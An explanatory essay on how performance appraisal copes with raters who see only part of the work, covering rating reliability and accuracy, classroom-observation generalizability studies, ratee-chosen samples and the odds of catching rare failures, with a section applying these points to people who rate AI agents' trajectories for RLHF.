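# How workplace performance appraisal handles raters who see only part of the work, and what carries over to people who rate AI agents

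## What is a performance appraisal, and why does the rater see so little of the work?

A performance appraisal is a formal judgement of how well an employee has done a job over some period, usually a year. The employee is called the ratee, and the person who gives the rating is called the rater. In most organisations the rater is the ratee's immediate supervisor. The practice goes back at least to Robert Owen's British cotton mills in the early 1800s, and it spread through American firms after the Second World War. It is now close to universal. Murphy and DeNisi, in *New approaches to dealing with performance management*, cite a survey of 472 organisations in 22 countries, virtually all of which had a formal system. Industrial-organisational psychologists, who study behaviour at work, have been studying how good the ratings are for about a century. Much of the difficulty of rating well comes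 from the supervisor being elsewhere while most of the work is done.

### How an appraisal works

Pollack and Pollack, in *Using 360 Degree Feedback Performance Appraisal*, describe the traditional appraisal cycle at the US Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency. The supervisor and employee write a work plan at the start, and the employee carries it out. The supervisor reviews progress halfway through and, at the end, tells the employee how well the work fulfilled the plan. Most American employers hold formal reviews once a year. Ragan's *The demise of the annual performance review has been greatly exaggerated* cites a 2021 survey of 344 US companies, in which 63% held them annually, 18% twice a year and 8% every quarter.

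The rating form usually divides the job into dimensions, such as quality of work, planning and cooperation, and the rater marks each one on a scale. Some scales use only numbers or adjectives. Others give an example of behaviour for each level, so that raters have the same understanding of what a 2 or a 4 means. Psychologists refined these formats for decades, with little benefit. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review of the evidence for the US government, concluded that the format makes little difference once the dimensions and scale points are clear, and that using more than five points adds little.

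One large American retailer kept only a single overall score from each manager's annual appraisal. *What Do Performance Appraisals Do?* (Cappelli and Conyon, 2016) studied some 4,400 of its managers, nearly all of them store managers, from 2001 to 2007. Every appraisal used the same form, which had ten categories. Six were fairly objective, such as the store's financial results against budget, and four were harder to measure, such as the ability to work with others. The supervisor decided how much weight to give each category and combined them into a score between 1 and 4.

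Managers with higher scores tended to get larger merit raises and bonuses, and they were promoted more often and demoted or dismissed less often. A score one point higher was associated with a chance of promotion about 14 percentage points higher, in a firm that promoted roughly 8% of its managers in a given year. (One point was a large difference, since the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.38.) Many companies tie pay to ratings, as the retailer did. In a 2015 debate among psychologists and practitioners over whether to abolish ratings (introduced by Pulakos in *Background to the Debate*), Alan Colquitt, Kevin Murphy and Rob Ollander-Krane cited a 2013 survey in which 89% of companies linked pay decisions to ratings.

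Employers use appraisals for more than pay and promotion. Murphy and DeNisi list four purposes: to compare employees with one another, to find one employee's strengths and weaknesses, to check other personnel systems such as hiring tests, and to keep a record that will hold up in a legal dispute. These purposes conflict. A decision about a raise needs a dependable overall rating, a training plan needs a profile of strong and weak points, and a system that provides one is often poor at providing the other. Employers also change the rules. In *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate*, Kupor (2026) announced that from August 2026 the US government would drop the second-lowest rating level for the employees the rules cover and lift its ban on forced distributions, in which the employer fixes the share of staff at each level.

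A rating can be wrong even when the rater has seen all of the work. Murphy and DeNisi distinguish the judgement, which is the rater's private view of the work, from the rating, which is what the rater is willing to state publicly. A supervisor may think the work deserves a 2 but give it a 4 to keep the peace. Such motives are a large problem, but unseen work causes trouble earlier, by limiting the evidence for the judgement itself.

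### Why most of the work goes unseen

Suppose a manager has to rate a software engineer. She sees him in a one-hour team meeting and a half-hour conversation each week. Over the year she also reads six of his code reviews, in which programmers comment on a proposed change before it goes into the product, and spends about an hour on each. In December he sends her a two-page summary of his achievements. If he works 46 weeks of 40 hours, the meetings, conversations and reviews come to 75 hours out of 1,840, or about 4% of his year. She sees the work itself only during the six hours of reviews, about a third of one per cent of his year, and spends the other 69 hours talking or hearing about it.

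The numbers are invented, but a manager could not easily do much better. *Span of Control*, by Harter, reports survey figures from the polling firm Gallup showing that the average number of people who report to one American manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. A minority of very large teams raises that average, and the median manager has five or six reports. But 97% of managers also have their own work to do, and it takes a median of 40% of their time. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 24 hours for managing. A manager with six reports could watch each of them for four hours, a tenth of the working week, but only by spending all of the managing time on watching.

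A rater with more time would still miss some of the work, because much skilled work has no outward form that an observer could recognise. When the engineer spends a morning deciding not to rewrite a module, there is nothing to see, though it may be his best decision of the quarter. The National Research Council makes this point about managers, who spend a large share of their time on things that nobody can observe or that belong to no particular task. Even in simpler jobs, the official list of tasks is a poor guide to what a rater should watch. The council's review cites a study in which enlisted infantrymen spent less than half their working time on the technical tasks they had trained for.

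The manager may also lack the expertise to judge the work. She may have stopped programming years ago, or may never have worked on the kind of system her engineer maintains. She can then read his code and still not be able to tell whether it is good. She can follow his explanation of it, though, and there is some evidence that supervisors rely on explanations. In a 1983 analysis of 14 studies, which the National Research Council recounts, John Hunter compared supervisors' ratings with tests of job knowledge and with work samples, in which employees carry out pieces of the job under test conditions. Job knowledge counted about twice as much as work-sample performance in determining the ratings. The psychologist Robert Guion suggested that supervisors mostly meet their employees in discussion, which shows what a person knows better than it shows what the person does. His other explanation was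 that a work sample captures someone's best effort during the test, while supervisors may be responding to ordinary effort. The data do not settle which is right, though the first would fit our manager rather well.

Distance and delay both make this worse. Murphy and DeNisi warn that managers of remote staff may not get enough opportunity to observe the performance they are supposed to give feedback on. A shortcut in the engineer's code may cause its first failure eighteen months later, when he has a new manager and has already had his raise. The results of developing junior colleagues also take years to appear. The National Research Council found evidence that once countable measures enter an appraisal, work that is harder to count or slower to show results gets less weight.

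So the manager relies on reports, some of them from colleagues. The fullest comes from the engineer, who knows more about his year than anyone and has the most to gain from a flattering account. Even if he is honest, he has only two pages and will probably not use one of them to describe the migration that went badly. In the debate that Pulakos moderated, Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane described the supervisor's task as observing someone for a year, gathering other people's observations, then sifting, weighing and combining all of this, usually with little or no training. They thought it was close to impossible to do well.

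Firms still leave appraisal to the supervisor, even though she sees little of the engineer's work, because she knows best what he was supposed to do. Cappelli and Conyon point out that a supervisor sets priorities as the year goes on and changes them when circumstances change. If she told the engineer in March to drop new features and train a recruit, his low output in spring should not count against him, and perhaps nobody else knows that.

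### Agreement and accuracy

Psychologists use the term "opportunity to observe" for how much of the ratee's relevant work the rater has been in a position to see. For the manager above, that is at most 4% of the hours. Hours are a crude measure, though, because she can learn more from an afternoon when the product breaks down than from a month of routine work. Describing the quality of the ratings themselves takes two more terms, which are easy to confuse.

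Interrater reliability is the correlation between two raters' independent ratings of the same ratees. It is 1 when the two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It does not measure differences in overall generosity, so if one manager rates everybody exactly a point higher than the other does, the correlation is still 1. Rating accuracy is how close the ratings are to a known standard or one that experts have established.

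Suppose two managers attend the same meetings and rate the same four engineers from 1 to 5. A panel of experts then spends months reviewing everything the engineers produced and how their code worked after release, and gives its own ratings.

| Engineer | First manager | Second manager | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Carla | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 4 |

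The two managers' ratings correlate at 0.99, which would normally count as excellent reliability. But the first manager's ratings correlate with the panel's at −0.85 and the second's at −0.80, which means both managers rank people in roughly the reverse of the panel's order. The first manager's ratings differ from the panel's by 2.5 points on average, and the second's by 2. Ana and Ben speak well in meetings, while Carla and Dev write code that does not break, and neither manager has ever looked at what happens after release. A third manager who attended the same meetings would probably agree with the first two.

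The example is contrived. In real teams, people who do well on the work their manager sees may often do well on the rest too, and then a partial view misleads less. But the 0.99 would look the same in either case. The National Research Council says that in real appraisals, consistency among raters does not prove accuracy and "can cloak systematic error".

### Why researchers study accuracy in the laboratory

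Workplaces lack the expert panel in the example. Checking a rating requires a more accurate, independent measure of the same performance, and a firm that had one would have little reason to use the rating. Cappelli and Conyon say there is typically no more accurate measure to compare with the scores from the retailer they studied.

Robert Heneman, whose work the National Research Council summarises, searched more than fifty years of publications for studies that compared supervisors' ratings with measures such as output counts, accident records and attendance. He found 23, covering 3,178 workers. The average correlation was 0.27 after statistical corrections, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.61. This does not show that supervisors rate badly, because the measures have limits of their own. A sales figure, for example, depends on the district as well as the salesperson, and it covers only one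 aspect of the job. In many of the studies, it is also unclear whether the count and the rating concerned the same aspect.

It is also hard to tell from the ratings alone whether they are accurate. In the debate that Pulakos introduces, Colquitt, Murphy and Ollander-Krane imagine one rater who gives fours and fives and another who gives twos and threes. The first may be lenient, the second may be harsh, or the first may have better people, and there may be no way to find out which. Similar marks for one employee on every dimension are ambiguous too. They could result from halo, the tendency of a general impression to influence ratings of separate aspects of the work, or the employee could be good at everything.

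Walter Borman addressed this problem in the 1970s by making videotapes of people playing managers and recruitment interviewers at different levels of effectiveness. A panel of experts rated each performance on each dimension to set the standard, and Borman compared other raters' scores with theirs. The National Research Council reports correlations of 0.69 for the managers and 0.64 for the interviewers, which Borman thought were higher than usual in real workplaces. Most of what psychologists know about rating accuracy comes from studies like this.

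In these studies, every rater watches the whole tape and fills in the form minutes later. The results show how well people judge work they have seen, under easier conditions than in any office. Unless the experimenter deliberately withholds some of the tape, they don't show how raters handle work they missed, which for the engineer's manager was 96% of the year.

### The same position with AI agents

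People now rate the work of AI agents as well. An agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions, which may include searching the web, running programs, editing files or sending messages. Its trajectory is the full record of its steps, its calls to outside tools, the results that came back, and its final report. Ratings of this work can be used to train the system as well as to make decisions about it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score the system's outputs or choose between pairs of them. Developers train a second model on those answers to predict what people will prefer, and then train the AI system to act in ways that get a high predicted rating. An engineer can ignore a bad appraisal, but RLHF changes the system's behavior to fit the ratings, including any mistakes raters made because they missed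 part of the work.

A person rating an AI agent may see only the final answer or an extract from the trajectory. A long task can run to hundreds of steps and far more text than anyone can read in the time available for one rating. The rating screen may also show only the answer because that is what a customer would see. A rater who opens the full record may not know enough to tell a sound step from a plausible one, just as the manager may not know enough to judge the code. Some consequences, such as somebody needing a deleted file next month, don't appear in the record. The rater is still better off than the manager in one respect, because the agent's trajectory usually exists and somebody with the time and knowledge could go back and read it, while nobody has a recording of the engineer's year.

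## Do ratings improve when the rater has seen more of the work?

The best-known workplace evidence on whether ratings improve when raters see more of the work is Hannah Rothstein's 1990 analysis of ratings of 9,975 supervisors in 79 organisations. Two people rated each supervisor, the direct manager and someone else well placed to judge. Rothstein examined whether the two raters agreed more closely when the supervisor had been there longer.

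### Agreement rises quickly, then slowly

Nobody had logged how many hours each rater spent watching, so opportunity to observe was estimated from the ratee's time on the job, which ranged from two weeks to more than twenty years. This measure is rough, since a veteran with a new manager counts as well observed. Interrater reliability still correlated strongly with the logarithm of months on the job, at 0.73 for one type of rating and 0.65 for the other (one covered the ratee's duties, the other abilities). These figures describe groups of ratees with different lengths of exposure, because an interrater correlation can't be calculated for a single person. Reliability rose most steeply in the first twelve months.

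On a logarithmic curve, agreement rises by the same amount each time exposure doubles. If reliability is *a* + *b* ln(*m*), where *m* is months of exposure and *a* and *b* are constants, then going from one month to two adds 0.69*b*. Going from nine months to ten adds 0.11*b*, less than a sixth as much. (The curve is undefined at zero months, so it can't give the gain from the first month.) Going from one month to twelve adds 2.48*b*, and adding that much again takes another 11 years.

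The curve seems to level off far below perfect agreement, though a logarithmic curve never becomes completely flat. Across all lengths of exposure, the correlation between the two raters averaged 0.51 for duties and 0.55 for abilities, weighted by the number of ratees. Most of the range of exposure lies after the first year, so the flatter part of the curve is probably not far above those averages.

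Some of the rise may come from the way correlations work. If every newcomer gets roughly a 3, small disagreements determine how they rank, and the correlation between raters is low even though their ratings are close together. When Rothstein corrected for differences in how widely the ratings were spread, months of exposure no longer helped predict agreement about duties and helped only slightly for abilities. This seriously qualifies the finding, but the correction may go too far, because a rater who has seen little of a newcomer's work might give a middling rating for that reason. The narrow spread would then result from limited exposure, and correcting for it would remove part of the effect Rothstein was looking for.

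Even if exposure does cause the rise, it increases agreement between raters, not necessarily accuracy. Raters who have known someone for years talk to each other about him, hear the same stories and notice whether he gets promoted, so they can both rate his reputation. People who do badly may also leave, which changes who remains in the long-service groups. All of this could raise agreement without either rater having watched more of the work, and Rothstein's data cannot separate it from the effect of watching.

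Other averages are similar or somewhat higher. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran and colleagues, 1996) pooled many studies and found a mean interrater reliability of 0.52 for supervisors' ratings of overall performance, though Rothstein's ratees made up about three quarters of the sample. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) objected that such averages include pairs in which one rater is a more senior leader. It kept only the 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the ratee and found a mean of 0.65. The higher figure is consistent with people closer to the work agreeing more, but the two averages come from different sets of studies.

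Seeing more of the work does not necessarily bring raters into agreement. Borman (1978), in *Exploring Upper Limits of Reliability and Validity in Job Performance Ratings*, reports that the raters of his videotapes knew the jobs well and had ample opportunity to observe, but were still far from perfect agreement. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, argue that raters differ from one another systematically, so the remaining disagreement is not just random error.

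### When experimenters control the viewing

In 1983, Robert Heneman and Kenneth Wexley assigned raters different viewing times and different delays before rating. Raters who watched for longer were more accurate, and accuracy was lower when they rated after a week's delay.

In an office, though, supervisors decide for themselves when to watch someone and when to get on with their own work. Favero and Ilgen (1983), in *The Effects of Ratee Characteristics on Rater Performance Appraisal Behavior*, built that choice into an experiment with 114 pharmacy students, who each played the head nurse of a fictitious hospital. Each student had an office with paperwork to do and, next door, a room with a video of a nurse called Kate. Watching Kate left less time for the paperwork, and the students had been promised $10 if they came in the top tenth at doing both jobs well. Everybody watched the first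 ten scenes. After that, two of the three groups could watch as much as they liked, while the experimenters set the viewing times of the third. About three weeks after the start, the students rated Kate on five dimensions, and Favero and Ilgen compared their ratings with those of ten graduate students who had watched the whole 48 minutes.

In Favero and Ilgen's experiment, students who watched more made smaller errors. The correlations between viewing time and error ran from −0.16 to −0.31, depending on how error was measured. Even the largest accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in error, and some of the correlation may arise because conscientious students both watch more and rate more carefully. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Heneman and Wexley also found that watching more helped, and their raters did not choose how long to watch. So watching more does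 seem to improve ratings, but its effect on Favero and Ilgen's students can't have been large.

While preparing the tape, Favero and Ilgen also had 25 undergraduates rate Kate after seeing only 24 minutes of it. Their ratings differed reliably from the graduate students' on just one of the five dimensions. With groups this small, that is weak evidence that half the tape was enough, but it fits a curve that flattens. (Researchers who observe classrooms have formulas for how many separate visits a dependable score needs.)

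### Delay, later work and the reason for watching

A supervisor who writes an appraisal in December has to remember work from March, after seeing months of later work. In *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* (1986), 183 people watched three videotaped lectures. The first was average, and the next two were both good for some viewers and both poor for others. Among people who rated after a delay, those who had seen the good lectures rated the average one higher than those who had seen the poor ones. The researchers suggested that raters tend to recall behaviour that fits their general impression of a person, and that later work changes the impression. If that is right, the engineer's manager may think better of his spring work because he had a good autumn. Seeing more of his work would then make her rating of the earlier part less accurate, at least if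 she leaves all the rating until the end.

But waiting does not always make ratings worse. In *Systematic Distortions in Memory-Based Behavior Ratings and Performance Evaluations* (1986), Murphy and Balzer had two groups of undergraduates, 46 and 36 people, watch four taped lecturers. The students rated two of the lecturers immediately and the other two from memory the next day. The next-day ratings showed more halo, as Murphy and Balzer expected, but they were also more accurate, which is surprising if halo is an error. Murphy and Balzer suggest that raters who have forgotten the details fall back on a general impression, which may keep more of what matters than the details do.

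Whether a general impression is a good guide depends on the ratee. In the lecture tapes that Murphy used in these years, the experts' scores for different aspects of a performance mostly rose and fell together, so a rater who knew how good a lecturer was overall knew most of what the separate scores would show. But a general impression of an engineer who writes excellent code and neglects his recruits would be wrong about either the code or the recruits. Murphy and Balzer's raters also waited a day before rating, while a manager writing an annual appraisal can be rating work from eleven months earlier.

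The reason for watching also matters. In *Effect of purpose of observation on accuracy of immediate and delayed performance* (1989), 182 people watched lectures either to rate the lecturer or to learn the material, then rated the lecturers immediately or after one, three or seven days. At the long delays, those who had watched to learn rated more accurately. The paper's tentative explanation is that people who watch in order to rate can form a judgement on the spot and later remember little else, whereas people who watched to learn have to work out a rating from what they remember of the lecture. This seems at odds with Murphy and Balzer's account, in which relying on an impression helps, though the difference between a day and a week may partly explain why. The finding is mildly good news for supervisors, who mostly watch people for reasons unrelated to appraisal. It also means that experiments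 in which rating is the only task may exaggerate how much a delay reduces accuracy in an office.

How the ratings will be used also affects how closely raters agree. Speer and colleagues found that agreement between two direct supervisors averaged 0.67 when the ratings were for research and 0.60 when the organisation was going to use them.

### Do raters know how little they have seen?

A partial view would do less damage if raters knew how partial it was, because they could watch more or rate more cautiously. But Favero and Ilgen found that describing the ratee as a recognizable type made raters stop watching sooner. Some of their students read that Kate was "the 'social activist' type", along with five traits that fit the label. Others read five traits that suggested no particular type: tender, unimaginative, clean, noninquisitive and artistic. In the main viewing session, students with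 the label chose to watch for 7.2 minutes on average and the others for 9.8. The label contained no information about her nursing. Favero and Ilgen could not show that it made the final ratings less accurate.

Getting to know someone also raises confidence faster than it raises accuracy. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, asked 40 college students to predict how their new roommates would describe themselves, once at the start of the semester and again six weeks later. Average confidence rose from 63% to 70%. Accuracy improved a little on three of the four questionnaires, but not by enough to distinguish from chance. In a separate study of dating couples, people thought they had exactly predicted about 22 of their partner's 37 answers about favourite activities, but the actual number was about 11. Swann and Gill argue that familiarity gives people a rich,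 connected picture of a person, which makes them feel sure even when the details have no bearing on the question. These studies tested judgements of personality and tastes rather than job performance, and 40 roommates are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a manager who has had fifty conversations with an engineer about his work could easily become more confident in rating him without becoming much more accurate.

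A rater's low confidence may be more informative than high confidence. Medical Xpress (2011) reported on research led by Jeremy Biesanz of the University of British Columbia into how accurately people judge someone's personality. People who thought they were moderately accurate were the most accurate, and those who were very confident did no better. So it is probably worth believing a rater who admits she doesn't know someone well, but a rater's certainty is harder to interpret.

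Some rating forms let raters admit this by offering "unable to evaluate" as an answer, and raters do use it. *Evaluation of physicians' professional performance* (Overeem, Wollersheim and colleagues, 2012) studied 146 Dutch hospital physicians rated by colleagues and patients. On the average question, 19.3% of fellow physicians, 17.7% of patients and 10% of other co-workers gave no rating. Among fellow physicians, the figure reached 38.9% on whether someone took an adequate part in research. In *When in Doubt, Ask the Patient*, 69 patients rated nine doctors in specialist training, and more than 30% answered "Not Assessable" on six of the eight questions about advocating for patients' health.

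Raters seem more likely to leave a question unanswered when they see less of the work it covers. *Multisource feedback as part of the Medical Board of Australia's Professional Performance* draws on 23,268 questionnaires about Australian doctors. Only 2.5% of colleagues who were doctors themselves left the question on clinical ability unanswered, compared with 15.7% of other colleagues. Most of the other colleagues still rated clinical ability, and they gave higher marks than the doctors did, 90% on average against 85%. Some of them may have had good grounds for their ratings, since nurses see a lot of a doctor's clinical work, though receptionists see very little.

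An unanswered question is also ambiguous. Overeem and colleagues suggest that some raters may leave a blank to avoid giving a bad mark. When the trainee doctors in the patient study rated themselves, they chose "Not Assessable" more than 30% of the time for four of the advocacy questions. They had seen their own work, so they probably meant that the questions didn't apply. Some forms, such as the one in *Remote assessment via video evaluation (RAVVE)*, include a question about how well the rater knows the physician, with answers from "not at all" to "very well". The answer helps to interpret a blank, but given Swann and Gill's results, it would be unwise to treat "very well" as a sign of accuracy.

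Designers can make the problem worse by dropping questions that raters leave blank. After a pilot, Overeem and colleagues dropped seven questions that more than 40% of raters had been unable to answer. *Cross-cultural challenges in assessing medical professionalism among emergency physicians* set the limit at 20% for a form used in Bahrain, and no question exceeded it. Dropping a question that hardly anyone can answer is reasonable, but if designers do this every time, the form gradually comes to cover only the work that raters happen to see, and nobody judges the rest.

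Suppose the engineer's manager has ten more hours to observe her staff next year. If Rothstein's curve reflects what raters learn, she should spend most of them on the recruit who started last month, because she has known the engineer for years and would learn little from another ten hours. She doesn't need the rating form with her while she watches, but she should write down what she thinks of each project soon after it ends, before the next one changes how she remembers it.

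## How many observations, by how many raters, make a sample of the work good enough?

The manager with ten extra hours for observing her staff could also ask a colleague to do half of the observing. Two raters with five hours each often produce a more dependable rating than one rater with ten. The best measurements of this difference come from schools. Lessons suit this research because they have a clear beginning and end, and researchers can film one and show it to many raters. A teacher who gives five lessons a day for 180 days gives 900 a year, and raters have typically watched one or two of them, according to *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough* (Hill, Charalambous and Kraft, 2012).

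### Splitting a score into parts

Generalizability theory is a method of splitting the variation in ratings into parts, so that one can see what to sample more. In the classroom case, it treats one rater's score for one lesson as a sum:

score = general average + teacher + rater's severity + rater's view of this teacher + lesson + remainder

The school wants to know the teacher part, which is how far this teacher's average over all possible raters and lessons lies above or below everybody else's. Severity is a rater's tendency to mark everyone low or high. A rater may also have a particular view of one teacher, perhaps because he likes quiet classrooms and hers is quiet. Severity and these particular views together make up the idiosyncratic rater effect, which is variation that other raters of the same people do not share. The lesson part reflects that some lessons go better than others,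 and the remainder covers everything else, such as a rater being tired that afternoon.

To estimate the size of each part, researchers have several raters score several lessons by each of a number of teachers. If a teacher's scores hardly change from lesson to lesson but change a lot from rater to rater, the lesson variance is small and the rater variance is large. The researchers can then calculate how reliable an average would be with other numbers of raters and lessons. Averaging several independent errors divides their variance by the number of errors, so for *j* raters, *k* lessons and *n* separate scores:

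reliability = T / (T + R/*j* + L/*k* + E/*n*)

T is the variance between teachers, R the variance from raters' particular views of teachers, L the variance between lessons by the same teacher, and E the remaining variance. *n* is *j* times *k* if every rater watches every lesson, and *k* if each lesson has only one rater. The result lies between 0 and 1, and is roughly the expected correlation between this average and a second one from new raters watching new lessons.

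Severity is not in the formula because a harsh rater who scores every teacher lowers all their scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. It matters when the school compares scores with a fixed pass mark, or when each teacher has a different rater. The denominator then needs one more term, the severity variance divided by *j*. When two raters each watched three mathematics lessons, Hill and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.81 for ranking teachers on how much their pupils took part in mathematical reasoning, but 0.60 for comparing the same scores with a fixed standard.

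### A worked example

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the variance in single scores divides into 0.39 for the teacher, 0.30 for raters' views of particular teachers, 0.10 for the lesson and 0.21 for the remainder. The school can afford four scores for each teacher. If one rater watches four lessons, the reliability is

0.39 / (0.39 + 0.30/1 + 0.10/4 + 0.21/4) = 0.39 / 0.7675 = 0.51

If four raters watch one lesson each, it is

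0.39 / (0.39 + 0.30/4 + 0.10/4 + 0.21/4) = 0.39 / 0.5425 = 0.72

The two calculations differ only in the rater term. Four lessons average out good and bad days in both cases, but the single rater brings the same view of the teacher to all four, so his 0.30 stays whole. Even if he watched all 900 lessons, the reliability would stay below 0.57. (A ceiling of this kind may be part of the reason why agreement in Rothstein's data levelled off so far below 1.) The same formula gives the results for other arrangements:

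| Arrangement | Scores per teacher | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, one lesson | 1 | 0.39 |
| One rater, four lessons | 4 | 0.51 |
| Two raters, two different lessons each | 4 | 0.63 |
| Four raters, all watching the same lesson | 4 | 0.63 |
| Four raters, one different lesson each | 4 | 0.72 |
| Four raters, all watching the same four lessons | 16 | 0.78 |

Sending all four raters to the same lesson wastes some of their time, because they all see the teacher on the same good or bad day. Having each rater watch all four lessons takes four times as many hours as having each watch a different one, and raises the reliability by only 0.06.

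### What the classroom studies found

The largest study of this kind was the three-year Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Gates Foundation, for which some 3,000 American teachers volunteered. Part of it compared four widely used rating forms. *The Reliability of Classroom Observations and Student Surveys in Non-Research Settings* (Ganimian, Ho and Campos Quintero, 2026) reports that the researchers needed four lessons, each with a different rater, to reach a reliability of about 0.65.

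The researchers then tested how reliably ordinary school staff scored lessons. In Hillsborough County, Florida, 53 principals and assistant principals and 76 peer raters, who were teachers on leave from their own classrooms, watched films of lessons by 67 volunteer teachers. Each rater scored 24 lessons. The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) reports a reliability of 0.51 when a teacher's own administrator scored one lesson. Adding a second lesson raised it to 0.58 if the same administrator scored both, and to 0.67 if a different administrator from the school scored the second.

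These three figures fit the formula closely. They imply that about half of the error in a single score came from the administrator's own view of the teacher, and the other half from the lesson and residual error. If so, an administrator who watched a teacher all year would reach a reliability of about 0.67, which two administrators can reach by watching one lesson each. Ho and Kane (2013) found in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel* that a rater's good or bad impression of a teacher from the first few videos tended to linger, which may help explain why the same rater's later scores add so little.

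Extra raters need not stay for the whole lesson. Scores from the first 15 minutes took a third of the time and were about 60% as reliable as scores from a full lesson. Reliability was 0.67 when the administrator watched one full lesson and three other raters each watched 15 minutes, compared with 0.58 when one administrator watched two full lessons. Both arrangements took 90 minutes in total. But raters often couldn't see some of the skills on the form in the first 15 minutes, so the MET project advised keeping at least one or two full-length observations. Hill and colleagues found a similar problem with half-hour visits. With one rater and one lesson, using only the first 30 minutes lowered the reliability for pupils' participation from 0.46 to 0.32, but did not lower it for the richness of the mathematics.

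On the four-point scale, administrators scored their own teachers 0.1 points higher than administrators from other schools did, and 0.2 points higher than peer raters did. These differences are larger than they look, because raters rarely used the top or bottom category. But the administrators ranked their teachers in much the same order as outsiders did, and made larger distinctions between them, which increased reliability. The MET project concluded that personal bias was not swaying the administrators. That is a reasonable reading of these scores, but the teachers had volunteered and the results had no consequences. A principal might score differently if a low score could lead to a colleague losing her job.

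### Whether to add raters or lessons

In Hillsborough, adding a second rater improved reliability more than adding a second lesson, but that isn't true everywhere. Hill and colleagues had nine raters score three lessons by each of eight mathematics teachers. For the richness of the mathematics, two raters watching one lesson gave a reliability of 0.58, and one rater watching two lessons gave 0.59. Differences in how raters saw particular teachers accounted for only about 8% of the variance, so a second rater had little to average out. The raters had trained for two days and passed a scoring test, which may have brought their views closer together. Eight teachers are too few for precise estimates, and Hill and colleagues warn that no single number of raters or lessons is best for every form and every group of raters.

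The number of visits matters most when the rater's task is simple and the work changes from day to day. Weston, Hayward and Laursen, in *When Seeing is Believing*, studied university mathematics courses. Their raters recorded whether activities such as lecturing or group work were going on in each two-minute interval, without judging quality. One rater was enough for that, with a reliability of 0.84. But teachers did different things on different days, so describing a course with a reliability of 0.80 took 11 visits out of about 45 classes in a semester. For the engineer's manager, this suggests getting a second opinion on whether his code is good, and looking at more weeks to learn how he spends his time.

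Most of these figures come from research projects, with trained raters and checks on their scoring. Ganimian and colleagues studied ordinary use at Enseñá por Argentina, a non-profit that places graduates as teachers in schools that struggle to recruit. It uses the scores to decide which teachers get extra support. Raters had a one-hour training session, some group work and a practice lesson to score, and they typically observed each of the 100 teachers twice in a given setting. Reliability ranged from 0 to 0.75, depending on the setting and who did the rating. At 0, the differences between teachers' scores were pure noise. The mean for a single observation was 0.39, the same as the mean of 44 earlier estimates from research in high-income countries. So ordinary use was no less reliable on average, but an organisation would be unwise to assume that its own raters match the average. A third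 observation would have added 0.06 to 0.09 to reliability during practice teaching, and about 0.08 during the school year.

In the Argentine data, reliability during practice teaching was highest when the same peer scored both of a teacher's lessons, and lowest when a different peer scored each. This does not show that using several raters is worse, because with only one rater per lesson, Ganimian and colleagues could not tell how somebody else would have scored it. A rater who scores both lessons probably brings the same view of the teacher to both, and the analysis counts that view as part of the teacher's performance, so a high reliability may mostly reflect the rater's consistency. With the shares from the worked example, the reported reliability would be (0.39 + 0.30) / (0.39 + 0.30 + 0.10/2 + 0.21/2), or 0.82, but the correlation with a new rater's average from two new lessons would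 be only 0.46. With a different rater for each lesson, the reported reliability would be 0.56, which is lower than 0.82 but correct.

### When the ratee chooses the sample

The formula assumes that the lessons in the sample are typical of the rest, as randomly drawn lessons would be on average. In Hillsborough, the researchers also let teachers choose which of their videos the raters would see. Ho and Kane found that the chosen lessons got higher average scores, but that teachers stayed in the same order. The Best Foot Forward Project (2014), a Harvard study of video in teacher evaluation, adds that scores from the chosen lessons varied more and were more reliable. Teachers may have left out their unusually bad days, which would reduce the variation between lessons by the same teacher.

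The Harvard researchers then ran a trial with 347 teachers and 108 administrators in three states and Los Angeles. Education Next's *Using Video to Make Classroom Observations More Fair, More Helpful* reports that teachers with cameras filmed 13 lessons each on average and chose which to submit for about three formal observations. *Best Foot Forward* (Greenberg, Nelson and Zelaya, 2015) reports that outside raters scored the chosen lessons higher than the others, but the two sets of scores were highly correlated, so letting teachers choose again left their ranking largely intact. The official scores of teachers with cameras were no higher than those of comparison teachers, whom administrators observed in person. One possible reason is that teachers also prepare for visits, so the comparison group was showing its better lessons too.

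Letting teachers choose which lessons are rated preserves their ranking only if everyone's best lessons are better than their ordinary ones by about the same amount. Suppose two teachers both average 2.5, but one teacher's lessons all score 2 or 3 and the other's score 1 or 4. With random samples, the two should score about the same in the long run. If they choose, the second teacher can submit her 4s and easily outrank the first. The Hillsborough and Harvard results suggest that few teachers differ this much, at least among volunteers. Even so, a chosen sample overstates how good a teacher's usual lesson is, so a school that wants to compare teachers with a fixed standard should select the lessons itself. The same applies if it wants to know about the worst lessons, since a teacher with 13 videos is unlikely to submit the one in which the class got out of control.

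### Rare failures

Random samples are not much better at finding rare failures unless they are very large. If a failure happens in a fraction *p* of lessons, the probability that *n* independent random checks all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a teacher humiliates a pupil in one lesson out of every hundred, or about nine times a year. Four random checks will miss this with probability 0.99⁴, or 96%. That probability is the same whether one rater does all four checks or four raters do one each, because four lessons are checked either way, although the reliabilities of those arrangements in the worked example are 0.51 and 0.72.

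| How often the failure happens | Chance that 4 checks miss it | Chance that 50 checks miss it | Checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lesson in 10 | 66% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1 lesson in 100 | 96% | 61% | 299 |
| 1 lesson in 1,000 | 99.6% | 95% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that the rater always recognises the failure. A rater who recognises it only half the time needs about twice as many checks.

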